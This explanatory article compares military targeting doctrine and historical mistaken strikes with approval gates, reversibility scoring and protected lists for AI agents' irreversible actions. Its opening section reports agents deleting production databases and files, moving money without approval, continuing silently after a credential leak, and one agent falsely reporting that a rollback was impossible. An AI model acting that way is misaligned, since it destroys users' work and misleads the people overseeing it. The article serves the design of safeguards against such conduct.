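# What Military Targeting Procedures Teach About Approving Irreversible Actions by AI Agents

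## Why compare an AI agent's irreversible actions with military strikes?

Military targeting is how armed forces choose, check and approve what they attack. A strike cannot be undone, so the checking has to come first, and armed forces have spent decades writing procedures for it. Official investigations record cases in which forces completed the procedures and still hit the wrong place. Companies that build and use AI agents face a similar problem. Their agents delete files, move money and change live services, often with nobody watching each step. Some of those actions cannot be undone either, and developers are adding approval steps to stop harmful ones before they happen.

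### Agents, irreversible actions and approval gates

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, for example to run commands or send payments. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A chatbot on its own only produces text. In an agent, the model also receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured request (a "tool call") when the task needs one (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*). A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. One session may repeat this cycle hundreds of times. A coding agent on a laptop usually has its user's permissions, so it can overwrite or delete anything the user could.

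An AI agent's action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with reasonable expense or effort. A payment to the wrong account may be irreversible if the recipient refuses to return the money or has already withdrawn it. Deleting a storage volume, which is a virtual disk in a cloud provider's data center, destroys the data on it if no backup exists elsewhere. Publishing a secret, such as a password or an access key, is also irreversible, because the owner can take the page down and change the secret but cannot take back what a stranger copied in the meantime.

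The words "at acceptable cost" extend that definition to actions that could be undone, but only at too high a cost. For example, a company that could rebuild a lost database only by retyping ten years of paper invoices has effectively lost it for good. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, counting an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the compensation is prohibitively expensive.

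An approval gate holds an action until a person or a separate system, called the approver, allows it. Banks use such gates for large transfers, where one employee enters the payment and another releases it. In a coding agent, the gate is usually an on-screen prompt that shows the command the agent is about to run and asks the user to allow or refuse it. The approver can also be a second AI model or a program that applies fixed rules.

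### Degrees of reversibility

Most actions fall somewhere between fully reversible and final. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tool calls into five levels. The lowest, R0, covers calls that only read. At R1, a repair restores the earlier state exactly, while at R2 it may leave a small difference that the owner accepts. The highest, R4, covers any call that delivers content to outsiders or that the system does not recognize.

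In this scheme, exact restoration requires that someone saved the earlier state in full, that whoever makes the repair already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup meets only the first condition, so having one does not guarantee exact restoration.

An agent's action can become harder to undo over time because other people keep working. Waghmare and Sufi ran small experiments in which an agent edited a file, a second writer changed it, and the experimenters then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions kept both when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes unresolved. Similarly, deleting a table that the agent had added to a database made the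 database look as it had before, but also deleted a row that someone had since added to the table.

Delay can also help if the effect has not yet happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists "pausable" effects alongside reversible, compensable and irreversible ones, and mentions that some transactions have cancellation windows. Once the effect has left the system, undoing the command achieves little. Zhong and colleagues write that "a leaked credential cannot be unread." Similarly, reverting a file on one's own machine does not withdraw a software release that customers have already installed.

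These degrees can be given numbers. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls before they run, scores each call between 0 and 1 according to the kind of undoing available:

| What would undo the action | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | *w* |
| Compensation that leaves a loss | *w* × (1 − *loss*) |
| An inverse that works only within some limit | *w* while the limit holds, otherwise 0 |
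| Nothing, because the action uses something up for good | 0 |
| Nothing, because the effect lies outside the system | 0 |

Here *w* is a weight for the recorded relation between the action and its remedy, and *loss* is a weight for the kind of loss that remains. If *w* is 1 and a refund has a loss weight of 0.2 for fees, the original payment scores 0.8. The third row is the interesting one for anyone designing a gate, because the same action can score 1 in the morning and 0 in the afternoon if a cancellation deadline passes in between.

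Some actions are irreversible only because the system wasn't built to undo them. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot of whatever an agent is about to overwrite or delete, and argues that no action inside the system's own domain is then truly irreversible. It makes an exception for sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services, which it proposes a human should approve. Snapshots are a fair argument against requiring approval for every action, because where one is easy to take, it may do more good than a question to a tired user. But the snapshot has to survive the mistake, and an agent with enough authority can delete the saved copy together with the original.

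People also misjudge what they can undo. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted an application's live database and then reported that a rollback was impossible. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the platform's rollback restored the data. It is also easy to overestimate what can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi rated how hard tools are to undo, and one of them reviewed 148 of the draft ratings. He agreed with 75, rated 67 tools as harder to undo, and rated six as easier. He mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so the figures do not measure accuracy. The disagreements are still informative because they were about who can carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might already have seen the result.

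### Accidents in 2026

In February 2026 a coding agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources according to a "state file" listing what exists. The state file was out of date, and when the agent ran the command that destroys everything on the list, it deleted the live database and its automated snapshots. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* recounts that the data was recovered a day later from a full copy that Amazon's support staff held internally. The owner had no authority to restore that copy and had to ask Amazon to do it.

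A case from September 2026 ended worse. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of a developer's working files in 103 seconds. The developer had asked it to repair software for analyzing stock options, making and testing the changes on copies and leaving the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something", from the agent's message to the developer) adds that ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last one involved rebuilding the test area, which contained 614 Windows "junctions". A junction looks like a folder but points to another location on the disk, in this case the live files. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, when it was meant to delete only some 7,300. It also wiped the stored contents of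 Git, the program that keeps a project's past versions. Git could still list thousands of file names, but SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. All of this coverage goes back to one Reddit post, which has since disappeared, so the exact figures are one person's account.

Another widely reported loss may not have been an agent accident. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent on a production company's server had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the story and noted that the agent's role was disputed. Five days later, the broadcaster TV4 said its investigation had found human error and no AI involvement, and that a backup had failed, according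 to Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026). The deletion was expensive but can be repaired, because the raw footage survives and editors can cut the season again, though the premiere has been postponed into 2027.

Several groups have tried to count real accidents caused by AI agents. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) reviewed 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases relevant to businesses. They report that in 188 of these, an AI system caused harm with no outside attacker. Their examples range from the deletion of the software company PocketOS's production database to an agent moving about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) between a user's own accounts without approval. The study comes from Cyera, a security vendor with an interest in the problem looking large. Its figures are also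 inconsistent. It elsewhere describes the 188 as cases that touched companies' live systems, which is a different criterion, and the categories it lists add up to 218. The study is better evidence that various kinds of accidents happen than of how many there have been.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is stricter in that its 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026 separate actual harm from attacks that researchers only showed to be possible. Zhong and colleagues make a similar separation among 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and they also looked at recovery. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People are probably more likely to report a permanent loss publicly than one they quickly reversed, so the true share of permanent losses may well be lower. None of these collections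 gives an accident rate, because nobody has counted the actions that went well.

### What a strike and such an action have in common

The most obvious similarity between an agent's irreversible action and a military strike is that the effect is final. An organization can notice and correct an ordinary mistake after acting, but when correction is impossible or very difficult, all the care has to come before the act. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that the less repairable an agent's action is, the more evidence and independent review it justifies in advance. Targeting procedures rest on the same reasoning.

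Both decisions also depend on records that may be wrong. An officer who approves a strike normally works from coordinates, images and an intelligence file, without having seen the building in person. An agent works from file names, configuration files and lists of resources. The Terraform command at DataTalks.Club worked as intended, but its list of resources no longer matched reality. In the September case, the label "folder" was wrong 614 times. Checking only whether the agent was allowed to delete things in the test area would not have stopped that deletion.

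In both military strikes and agent actions, knowledge is also divided among several parties. Analysts, planners, lawyers, commanders and aircrew each know part of what there is to know about a target, and a fact known to one of them may never reach the person who decides. With an agent, the user knows which files are precious, the model has the task as the user phrased it, and the harness has the text of the command. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a routine command to build a program containing a malicious third-party component. The component reads the user's access key, but the approval prompt shows only the build command, and neither the user nor the agent learns what the component did. In 68% of the reports they collected that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

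Finally, both settings involve pressure to act fast. A military target may move, or may threaten troops who need help now. With agents, the pressure comes mostly from users, who want work done without attending to every step. Stopping the agent for approval at each of several hundred calls takes away much of that benefit. Speed also leaves people less time to intervene. In the September deletion, more than half of the files would have been gone after one minute if the agent deleted them at an even pace.

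The likeness has limits, the plainest being that strikes kill people and no backup restores them.

The comparison depends on three safeguards for agents that have close counterparts in targeting. Approval gates correspond to the point at which a commander authorizes a strike. Independent verification is a second check that does not rely on the information or reasoning of the first. It matters most when a record is wrong, because an approver who reads the same outdated list as the agent will probably reach the same answer. Protected-object lists name the data, accounts and systems that an agent may not alter, or may alter only under stated conditions, much as armed forces keep lists of hospitals and other sites they may not attack.

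## How does a target get from nomination to strike?

In US forces, a commander gives approval late in the targeting process, after intelligence staff have compiled a file on the target, operations officers and lawyers have reviewed it, and analysts have estimated the harm to people nearby. The armed forces call the whole process the joint targeting cycle ("joint" means that several services work under one commander). The newest public description, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the cycle into six phases, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) covers the same six. The phases can overlap, and a commander may depart from the doctrine in exceptional circumstances.

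The following case, including all its figures, is invented to make the cycle easier to follow. A US-led force is fighting an armed group that fires rockets at a port. An informant reports that the group keeps its rockets in a commercial warehouse on the edge of a town, across the street from a bakery.

### From an informant's report to a target folder

The cycle begins with phase 1, before anyone has heard of the warehouse. The joint force commander, who is in charge of the whole operation, sets its objectives and issues targeting guidance. The guidance covers priorities, criteria for identifying targets and the actions that forces may take against them. It also names anyone who may validate targets or approve the target list on the commander's behalf. A rocket store is a plausible target if the objective is to stop the rocket fire, but the proposal should go no further if striking it would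 serve no stated objective.

In a NATO operation, member governments are also involved at this stage through the North Atlantic Council, where they decide together. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the Council approves the sets of permitted targets and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how military units may use force.

Intelligence staff do most of the work in phase 2, target development. They first study how the group obtains, stores and fires its rockets, to see whether losing this warehouse would matter. The loss might make little difference to a group with nine other stores. They then open an electronic target folder for the building, with its coordinates, images, legal notes and the evidence that it holds weapons.

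Evidence of a target's function is the hardest to get right. Sensors can establish a building's location and size, but analysts usually have to infer what happens inside. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a target's functional characteristics are "often difficult to discern." Yet the US definition of a target covers only things that perform a function for the adversary. NATO's broader definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a capability to create an effect.

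As the folder fills up, the warehouse moves through several lists. It starts as a nomination and becomes a candidate target once the folder meets the required standard. After validation it joins the joint target list, or the restricted target list if there are conditions on striking it. The air, land, sea and other components of the force then nominate targets for a given period, and staff merge the nominations into one draft list in order of priority.

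The warehouse can drop off the list at any of these points, but the Joint Chiefs caution commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target may make a whole list ineffective. That is sensible military advice, but it may discourage an officer with only a vague doubt about one building from raising it.

### Vetting and validation

Target vetting and target validation both happen in phase 2 and are easy to confuse. In vetting, intelligence analysts check that the information behind a proposed target is accurate. Validation is a check that striking the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law and the rules of engagement.

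Under the 2018 doctrine, vetting is optional. The joint force commander starts it for targets that seem likely to be mischaracterized or that may have both civilian and military uses. The force's intelligence directorate then coordinates the vetting with the national intelligence agencies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) describes these agencies as organizations that do not explicitly support targeting, though their analysis may help with it.

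The agencies might report that satellite images of the warehouse fit a furniture wholesaler as well as a weapons store. The commander could still go ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the agencies' replies do not restrict the commander's authority to strike and are meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike."

The Joint Chiefs explain that vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave less time for the risky ones. That is a fair reason, but the commander then has to suspect a problem before ordering the check most likely to find it. If the warehouse folder looks convincing, it may never go to the agencies. The doctrine is also inconsistent, because it describes validation as a step for "vetted" candidates, as if every candidate had been vetted. NATO's 2021 edition dropped vetting on the grounds that it is a national responsibility.

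Each candidate target must be validated. A target validation board or a similar body reviews it, and the joint force commander is ultimately responsible for the result. In a formal reservation to the NATO doctrine, the United States said that its own procedure requires review by intelligence staff, operations staff and a legal adviser. NATO also requires review by a gender adviser, who considers how an operation affects women and men differently, but the United States does not accept that requirement.

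A validation board works largely from the folder. If the folder describes a building as a rocket store, the board can reasonably conclude that destroying it is lawful and useful, but that conclusion is wrong if the building actually holds furniture. Validation is therefore a poor substitute for vetting, even when the board does its job well.

### Estimating harm to civilians

In phase 3, specialists from the component that may carry out the strike work out which weapons could destroy the warehouse and what else those weapons would damage. They also consider options that don't involve force. They produce a set of possible weapon-target pairings, each with an estimate of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian objects. The proposed strike can fail at this phase if no available weapon could destroy the warehouse while keeping collateral damage to an acceptable level.

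The collateral damage estimate follows a fixed five-level method, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A newer edition dates from July 2024, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still teaches the same five levels. The levels rely on the "collateral effects radius," which is roughly the distance from the impact within which a weapon may harm people or property that the force wants to spare. If no such people or property are inside the radius, the analysis ends. Otherwise the analyst goes up a level and uses more specific information.

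| Level | Name | What the analyst asks, in simplified form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial analysis | Is anything of concern nearby, on cautious general assumptions? |
| 2 | General analysis | Would a broad class of weapon, such as guided bombs, avoid it? |
| 3 | Weaponeering analysis | Would a particular warhead and fuze avoid it? |
| 4 | Refined analysis | Would further adjustments, or the way nearby buildings are built, reduce the risk enough? |
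| 5 | Casualty analysis | How many civilians would the strike probably kill or injure? |

The bakery is 40 meters from the point where the bomb would land. At level 1 the radius is 200 meters, so the bakery is well inside it. A guided bomb reduces the radius to 100 meters, and a smaller warhead that explodes deep inside the warehouse reduces it to 60. After level 4 the radius is 45 meters and still reaches half of the bakery. The analyst therefore has to estimate casualties, which in simplified form means multiplying four numbers:

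*expected casualties = floor area × share of the building affected × people per square meter × casualty factor*

The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the weapon would probably kill or injure. If the bakery has 300 square meters of floor, half of it in the affected area, with one person per 20 square meters in the daytime and a casualty factor of 0.4, the estimate is 300 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4, or three people. At night, with one person per 100 square meters, the estimate falls to 0.6, so planners would probably choose to strike then. But bakers often start work well before dawn, so the night estimate is too low if the population table treats the bakery as an ordinary shop.

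Analysts need training to do this work. The Joint Targeting School's course takes five days and ends with a practical and a written exam, each with a pass mark of 80%. Anyone who fails either exam has to repeat the whole course. Passing the exams does not show that the tables match what happens in real strikes. The Defense Department says the process is rigorous and that staff routinely update it with data from weapons and strikes, according to Defense Daily. Another Defense Daily report included the argument that recalibrating the method could correct any systematic underestimate of civilian casualties.

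The estimate covers only the building in the target folder, so an analyst can correctly calculate the danger to the bakery even if the rockets are in a different warehouse two streets away. The 2015 edition reworded the first of the method's basic questions to make clear that positive identification is not mainly the estimator's job.

### Who approves the strike

The joint force commander decides in phase 4. Staff normally present a summary of the plan, with a draft list of targets that the commander can approve, reject or change. The warehouse is one entry on that list. A coordination board may have reviewed the list first, but mainly to fit the components' plans together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise the board not to become too involved in tactical decisions. Unless someone has raised a concern about the warehouse, the commander may approve it without discussing it separately.

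The strike might also not go ahead if the list contains more targets than the force can hit in the period. The intelligence agencies can also repeat concerns they raised during vetting, for example that watching the warehouse would reveal more about the group than destroying it. After approval, the components issue tasking orders to the units that will carry out the strikes.

Regional commands normally define which targets are "sensitive," for instance because of a high probability of collateral damage, diplomatic consequences or water contamination. Staff refer a target to the Secretary of Defense or the President when the expected collateral damage exceeds the criteria.

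Suppose in this operation the air commander may approve strikes with no expected civilian casualties, the joint force commander may approve those with an estimate of up to two, and anything higher is sensitive. The daytime strike on the warehouse, with an estimate of three, would go to Washington. The night strike, with an estimate of 0.6, would stay with the joint force commander. The estimate affects who makes the decision as well as what they decide, so planners who want a quick answer have an incentive to lower it. This is good for civilians if planners choose a smaller bomb, but they could also pick a population figure because it is low, which could understate the risk.

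US forces used to limit what commanders in the field could approve with an explicit number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Defense Daily reported that it disappeared from doctrine in 2018. That year's doctrine bars commanders from using a number alone to decide whether to strike or whether to refer the decision upward. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that such a number was still valuable because it forced commanders to discuss civilian casualties. Her point is persuasive even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, because a fixed threshold makes the discussion happen even when nobody wants to have it.

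The level of authority needed to approve a strike can also change while the danger to civilians stays the same. During the campaign against Islamic State, the commander of US Central Command originally had to decide how much risk was acceptable in a strike that might cause civilian casualties. *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the coalition later let the task force commander or his deputy decide.

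### The legal duties

Many of these checks reflect duties in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack if the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Even after approval, the attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

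Under Article 52 of the treaty, an attacker who is unsure whether an object normally used for civilian purposes is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. The article's examples are places of worship, homes and schools. The presumption would probably cover a commercial warehouse too, but it would not cover an army depot. Similarly, under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

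The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it and so is not bound by it, but it accepts much of Article 57. In 1987 Michael Matheson, a senior State Department lawyer, said publicly that the United States supported the principle of taking all practicable precautions to minimize harm to civilians. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* also requires feasible precautions, and discusses canceling or suspending an attack based on new information as one of them.

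The rule on doubt has been more controversial. NATO's 2021 doctrine includes the presumption of civilian use, but the United States entered a reservation against it, arguing that customary international law contains no such presumption and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. The Defense Department moved closer to the treaty in July 2023, when it revised its manual. Under the revised text, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

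For the warehouse, the practical difference depends on how much information is enough. One informant's report does "indicate" a rocket store, but might well leave doubt. Neither the treaty nor the revised manual sets a required percentage of certainty.

Soldiers call the warehouse "dual-use" if the group keeps rockets in one half and a trader keeps furniture in the other. Germany pointed out in its reservation to the NATO doctrine that a civilian facility loses its protection from attack when a force uses it for a military purpose. The planners would still have to weigh the expected harm to the trader and the bakery.

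### Positive identification

In phase 5, the unit that received the order plans the mission in detail and carries it out. Its planners check that the warehouse still matters to the objectives and that its location is accurate. The phase produces mission plans and, finally, an order to engage.

Before releasing a weapon, a force needs positive identification, meaning the required degree of certainty that the object it is about to strike is the approved target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as an identification based on observing and analyzing the target's characteristics, for example by sight or from electronic signals. The required certainty varies because each major command sets its own requirements. In Iraq in 2003, US land forces carried a card of rules that required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. For strikes on terrorists outside the United States, a later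 policy required "near certainty" about the person's identity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Drone strikes require ‘near certainty’ of target ID*. The policy also normally required near certainty that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants.

A person's face or voice can help confirm who they are, but positive identification of a building may establish only that the roof in the camera image matches the one in the target folder. The aircrew can be certain they have found the right address without learning anything new about the rockets.

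This phase is also the last chance to stop the attack. If the crew sees a crowd outside the bakery or civilians carrying furniture out of the warehouse, the facts behind the approval have changed, and the crew can hold fire and report back.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

So far the warehouse has been an example of deliberate targeting, in which the force plans a strike in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff find, or decide to strike, too late for the normal planning cycle. It usually takes place within the current 24-hour period. Suppose that at noon a drone crew sees men loading long crates from the warehouse onto a truck, which could be anywhere by evening.

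The force now works through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff *find* the truck by detecting it and judging that it may be a target. To *fix* it, they direct sensors at it, identify it, determine its location and estimate how long they have. They *track* it from then on, and if they lose it they may have to fix it again. In the *target* step they validate it, choose a weapon, resolve any restrictions, estimate collateral damage and obtain a decision. They then *engage* it and *assess* the initial result. NATO's version has a seventh step, "exploit," before the assessment.

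Planned strikes also go through these steps, but mainly to confirm earlier decisions. For the truck, staff must make most of those decisions for the first time.

| Check | Planned strike on the warehouse | Dynamic strike on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Target folder | Analysts develop it in full beforehand | Analysts gather enough for the legal and operational requirements, perhaps in less detail |
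| Vetting | Optional, with time for outside agencies to reply | Optional, with little or no time for a reply |
| Validation | A board reviews the folder before listing the target | Operations staff do it during the "target" step |
| Positive identification | Crews confirm a building that analysts have already studied | Staff establish it from live sensors during the "fix" step |
| Collateral damage estimate | Specialists compare several weapons in phase 3 | Staff make it during the "target" step, possibly for a moving target |
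| Approval | The commander approves a prioritized list | An officer with delegated authority may approve the single strike |

On paper, all of these checks remain except possibly vetting, which was already optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the same general standards of diligence apply to both kinds of targeting. But they accept that if one aircraft can both identify and attack a target, the steps may happen almost at the same time, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process." The services' more detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, so outsiders can't easily judge how much checking remains in practice.

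Under the doctrine, commanders deal with the shortage of time mainly by making decisions in advance. For especially dangerous or valuable targets, such as mobile missiles, the joint force commander can approve a category beforehand, state how much risk is acceptable and delegate authority to the people with the best view of events. The accepted risk to civilians may be higher for some targets, such as weapons of mass destruction. This preparation saves time in deciding whether a rocket truck is worth attacking, but someone still has to determine whether the crates on a particular truck contain rockets.

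### After the strike

In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts examine the physical damage and whether the target can still perform its function, then consider the effect on the larger system it belonged to. For the warehouse, they check whether the roof has collapsed, whether the group can still store anything there and whether fewer rockets hit the port. The effect on rocket attacks may take weeks to determine. Staff also assess how well the weapons worked, what collateral damage they caused and whether to attack again. They don't usually recommend a second attack based only on the first damage report, but they may make an exception for a confirmed miss.

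The records from this phase feed into the next round of targeting, so an error here can carry forward. From above, a destroyed building that held furniture looks much like one that held rockets. Large secondary explosions would support the informant's report. If there were none, analysts would have reason to recheck it, although the group might have moved its rockets the day before.

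## Why have approved strikes hit the wrong place?

A strike can pass every check in the targeting cycle and still destroy the wrong building, because most of the checks rely on the same target folder. Bad records are only one cause. Someone with the authority to do so approved each of the four American strikes described here, which hit an embassy, a hospital, an aid worker's car and a school. Crootof (2026) describes the last three as preventable in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

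Official findings exist for the strikes in Belgrade (1999), Kunduz (2015) and Kabul (2021). The Pentagon has investigated the 2026 strike in Minab but has not published the result, so outsiders know about it only from journalists and mostly anonymous officials.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. The crew hit the building they aimed at, but the planners had mistaken it for the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 meters away.

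George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July. The CIA had proposed the target itself, though it did not normally put together target packages on its own. Its officers had the correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a guided bomb needs coordinates. They looked for the address on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and on a US government map from 1997. None of the three showed the directorate or the embassy's current location.

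An officer therefore estimated the position with a land navigation technique that the military teaches for locating distant or inaccessible points. He compared addresses on two streets to judge where number 2 should be, which works only if the numbering advances at a similar rate along both. Someone looking for an office on foot can correct an error of 300 meters by asking for directions. Tenet told the committee that the technique was acceptable for finding a general location but completely unsuitable for precision targeting.

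Once the officer had turned his estimate into coordinates, it looked as exact as any surveyed position. Nothing in the package showed later reviewers that the location was a guess. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times article in which Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues recalled the Belgrade strike after the one in Minab.

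The second check should have worked even with the wrong coordinates, because reviewers compared the aim point with databases of protected places such as embassies. But China had moved its embassy from old Belgrade to New Belgrade in 1996, and the military and intelligence databases still had the old address. American officials had visited the new building several times, but they had no reason to think about targeting databases, and nobody updated the address.

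The strike therefore required two separate errors. A correct position for the directorate would have sent the bombs elsewhere, and a correct entry for the embassy would have shown a conflict at the aim point. The reviewers caught neither error because they had no source independent of the faulty ones. The outdated list caused a similar problem for the agent that deleted DataTalks.Club's database, although there one bad record was enough.

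One intelligence officer did suspect that the coordinates were not those of the directorate's headquarters, though he had no idea that the building was an embassy. He phoned colleagues about it before the strike and tried again on the day itself, but his concern never reached a senior manager who could have stopped the mission. He had no formal way to put a target on hold, so the outcome depended on whom he reached and how seriously they took him.

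Tenet said that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin." In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. Tenet had an obvious interest in calling it one, but his account is more credible than a vague apology would be because it is specific and embarrassing to his own agency.

### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

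The medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF) was running a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, when the Taliban captured the city in September 2015. MSF had given US forces the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on the US no-strike list. In the early hours of October 3, an American AC-130 gunship, a large plane that circles its target and fires from its side, shelled the main hospital building for about half an hour. According to Crootof, at least 42 people died.

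US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Afghanistan, published its investigation in April 2016. Unlike in Belgrade, the approved location was correct. Afghan troops were planning to retake a compound of the National Directorate of Security, the Afghan intelligence service, from Taliban fighters. The American special forces commander on the ground authorized the gunship to fire on that compound, and his team gave the crew the correct coordinates. The compound was several hundred meters from the hospital.

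The first problem was that the crew took off without the usual briefing and without loading the no-strike list. They left more than an hour early because they believed troops urgently needed help. During the flight, an equipment failure prevented the aircraft from sending video or exchanging electronic messages with its headquarters, so the crew could not easily get the missing information.

Near Kunduz, the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to a wider orbit, where the aircraft's sensors were less accurate. When they entered the compound's coordinates, the sensors pointed to an open field. The crew reasonably concluded that the reading was wrong. They then looked for a building that matched the description they had received from the ground, and the hospital was the nearest large building that roughly fitted it.

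When the crew later returned to a closer orbit, this time the coordinates led the sensors to the correct compound. The investigators found that the crew still kept to the building they had already picked out by its appearance. A spoken description such as "a large building with a gate" fits many places in a city, so it was weaker evidence than coordinates that identified a single place.

The ground commander couldn't see either building. He depended on the crew to identify the target, and the crew depended on the description his team was relaying from Afghan troops. Neither side knew they were talking about different places, so further questions over the radio made both more confident without giving either new information about the building.

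About a minute before firing, the crew sent their headquarters at Bagram air base the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. The coordinates matched those of a hospital on the headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody there noticed. This was probably the best opportunity to prevent the attack, because comparing two sets of numbers would have been enough, but the staff had about a minute to do it and no system to do it automatically.

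MSF staff telephoned during the attack. According to the military's account, a call reached Bagram about 12 minutes after the firing began, and commanders took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening, by which time the aircraft had stopped firing.

Central Command disciplined 16 people. It concluded that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that nobody had known the building was a hospital. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place, so the detailed account comes from the organization that carried out the strike. That account still describes serious failures. The no-strike list had a correct entry for the hospital, but the crew didn't have that entry and headquarters didn't check the target against it.

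### The car in Kabul, 2021

On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans during the evacuation of the city. Three days later, a US drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization, and nine other people, seven of them children. The crew's commanders had believed the driver belonged to the local branch of Islamic State and was bringing explosives to the airport.

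This was dynamic targeting. US forces had intelligence that the group planned another attack and would use a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. Drone crews saw Ahmadi's car near a building that analysts had linked to the group, and followed it for about eight hours. They saw men load it with containers, which they took for explosives. Journalists later found that the containers probably held water, which Ahmadi was taking home from his office.

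Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings in November 2021. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The team believed a white Corolla was connected to a bomb, and it could interpret most of an aid worker's daily activities as support for that belief.

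A small calculation with invented figures illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the stop at the suspicious building raised the chance that the driver was an attacker to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The team then makes three observations, such as a bag changing hands, a detour and the loading of containers. To update the odds, one multiplies them by how many times likelier each observation is for an attacker than for an innocent driver:

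*new odds = old odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3*

If each observation is twice as likely for an attacker as for an innocent person, the new odds are 8 to 9, or a probability of about 47%. If the team believes each one is five times as likely, the odds become 125 to 9, or about 93%. The video is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how well the viewers can imagine an innocent explanation, which is harder after a day spent looking for a bomber. The formula also assumes that the observations are independent, which they were not if each made the viewers more suspicious of the next.

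Long observation is normally a good precaution, and it helped make this strike look careful. But eight hours of overhead video could not show what the containers held, which was the main question. Positive identification failed even though the crew never lost the car they meant to follow. Said concluded that they should have been looking for a different one.

The team also had to establish that the strike would not hit civilians. The review found that the video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch. According to Said, who knew what to look for, a person watching live without that knowledge could easily miss the child. CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children, but only seconds before the missile hit. An accurate warning is useless if it comes too late for the crew to divert the missile.

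After the strike, officials cited a second explosion as evidence that the car had contained a bomb. A later review found that a propane tank was a more likely source. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, initially called the strike "righteous," and the Pentagon defended it for more than two weeks. The Pentagon acknowledged the error on September 17, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements on the day of the strike.

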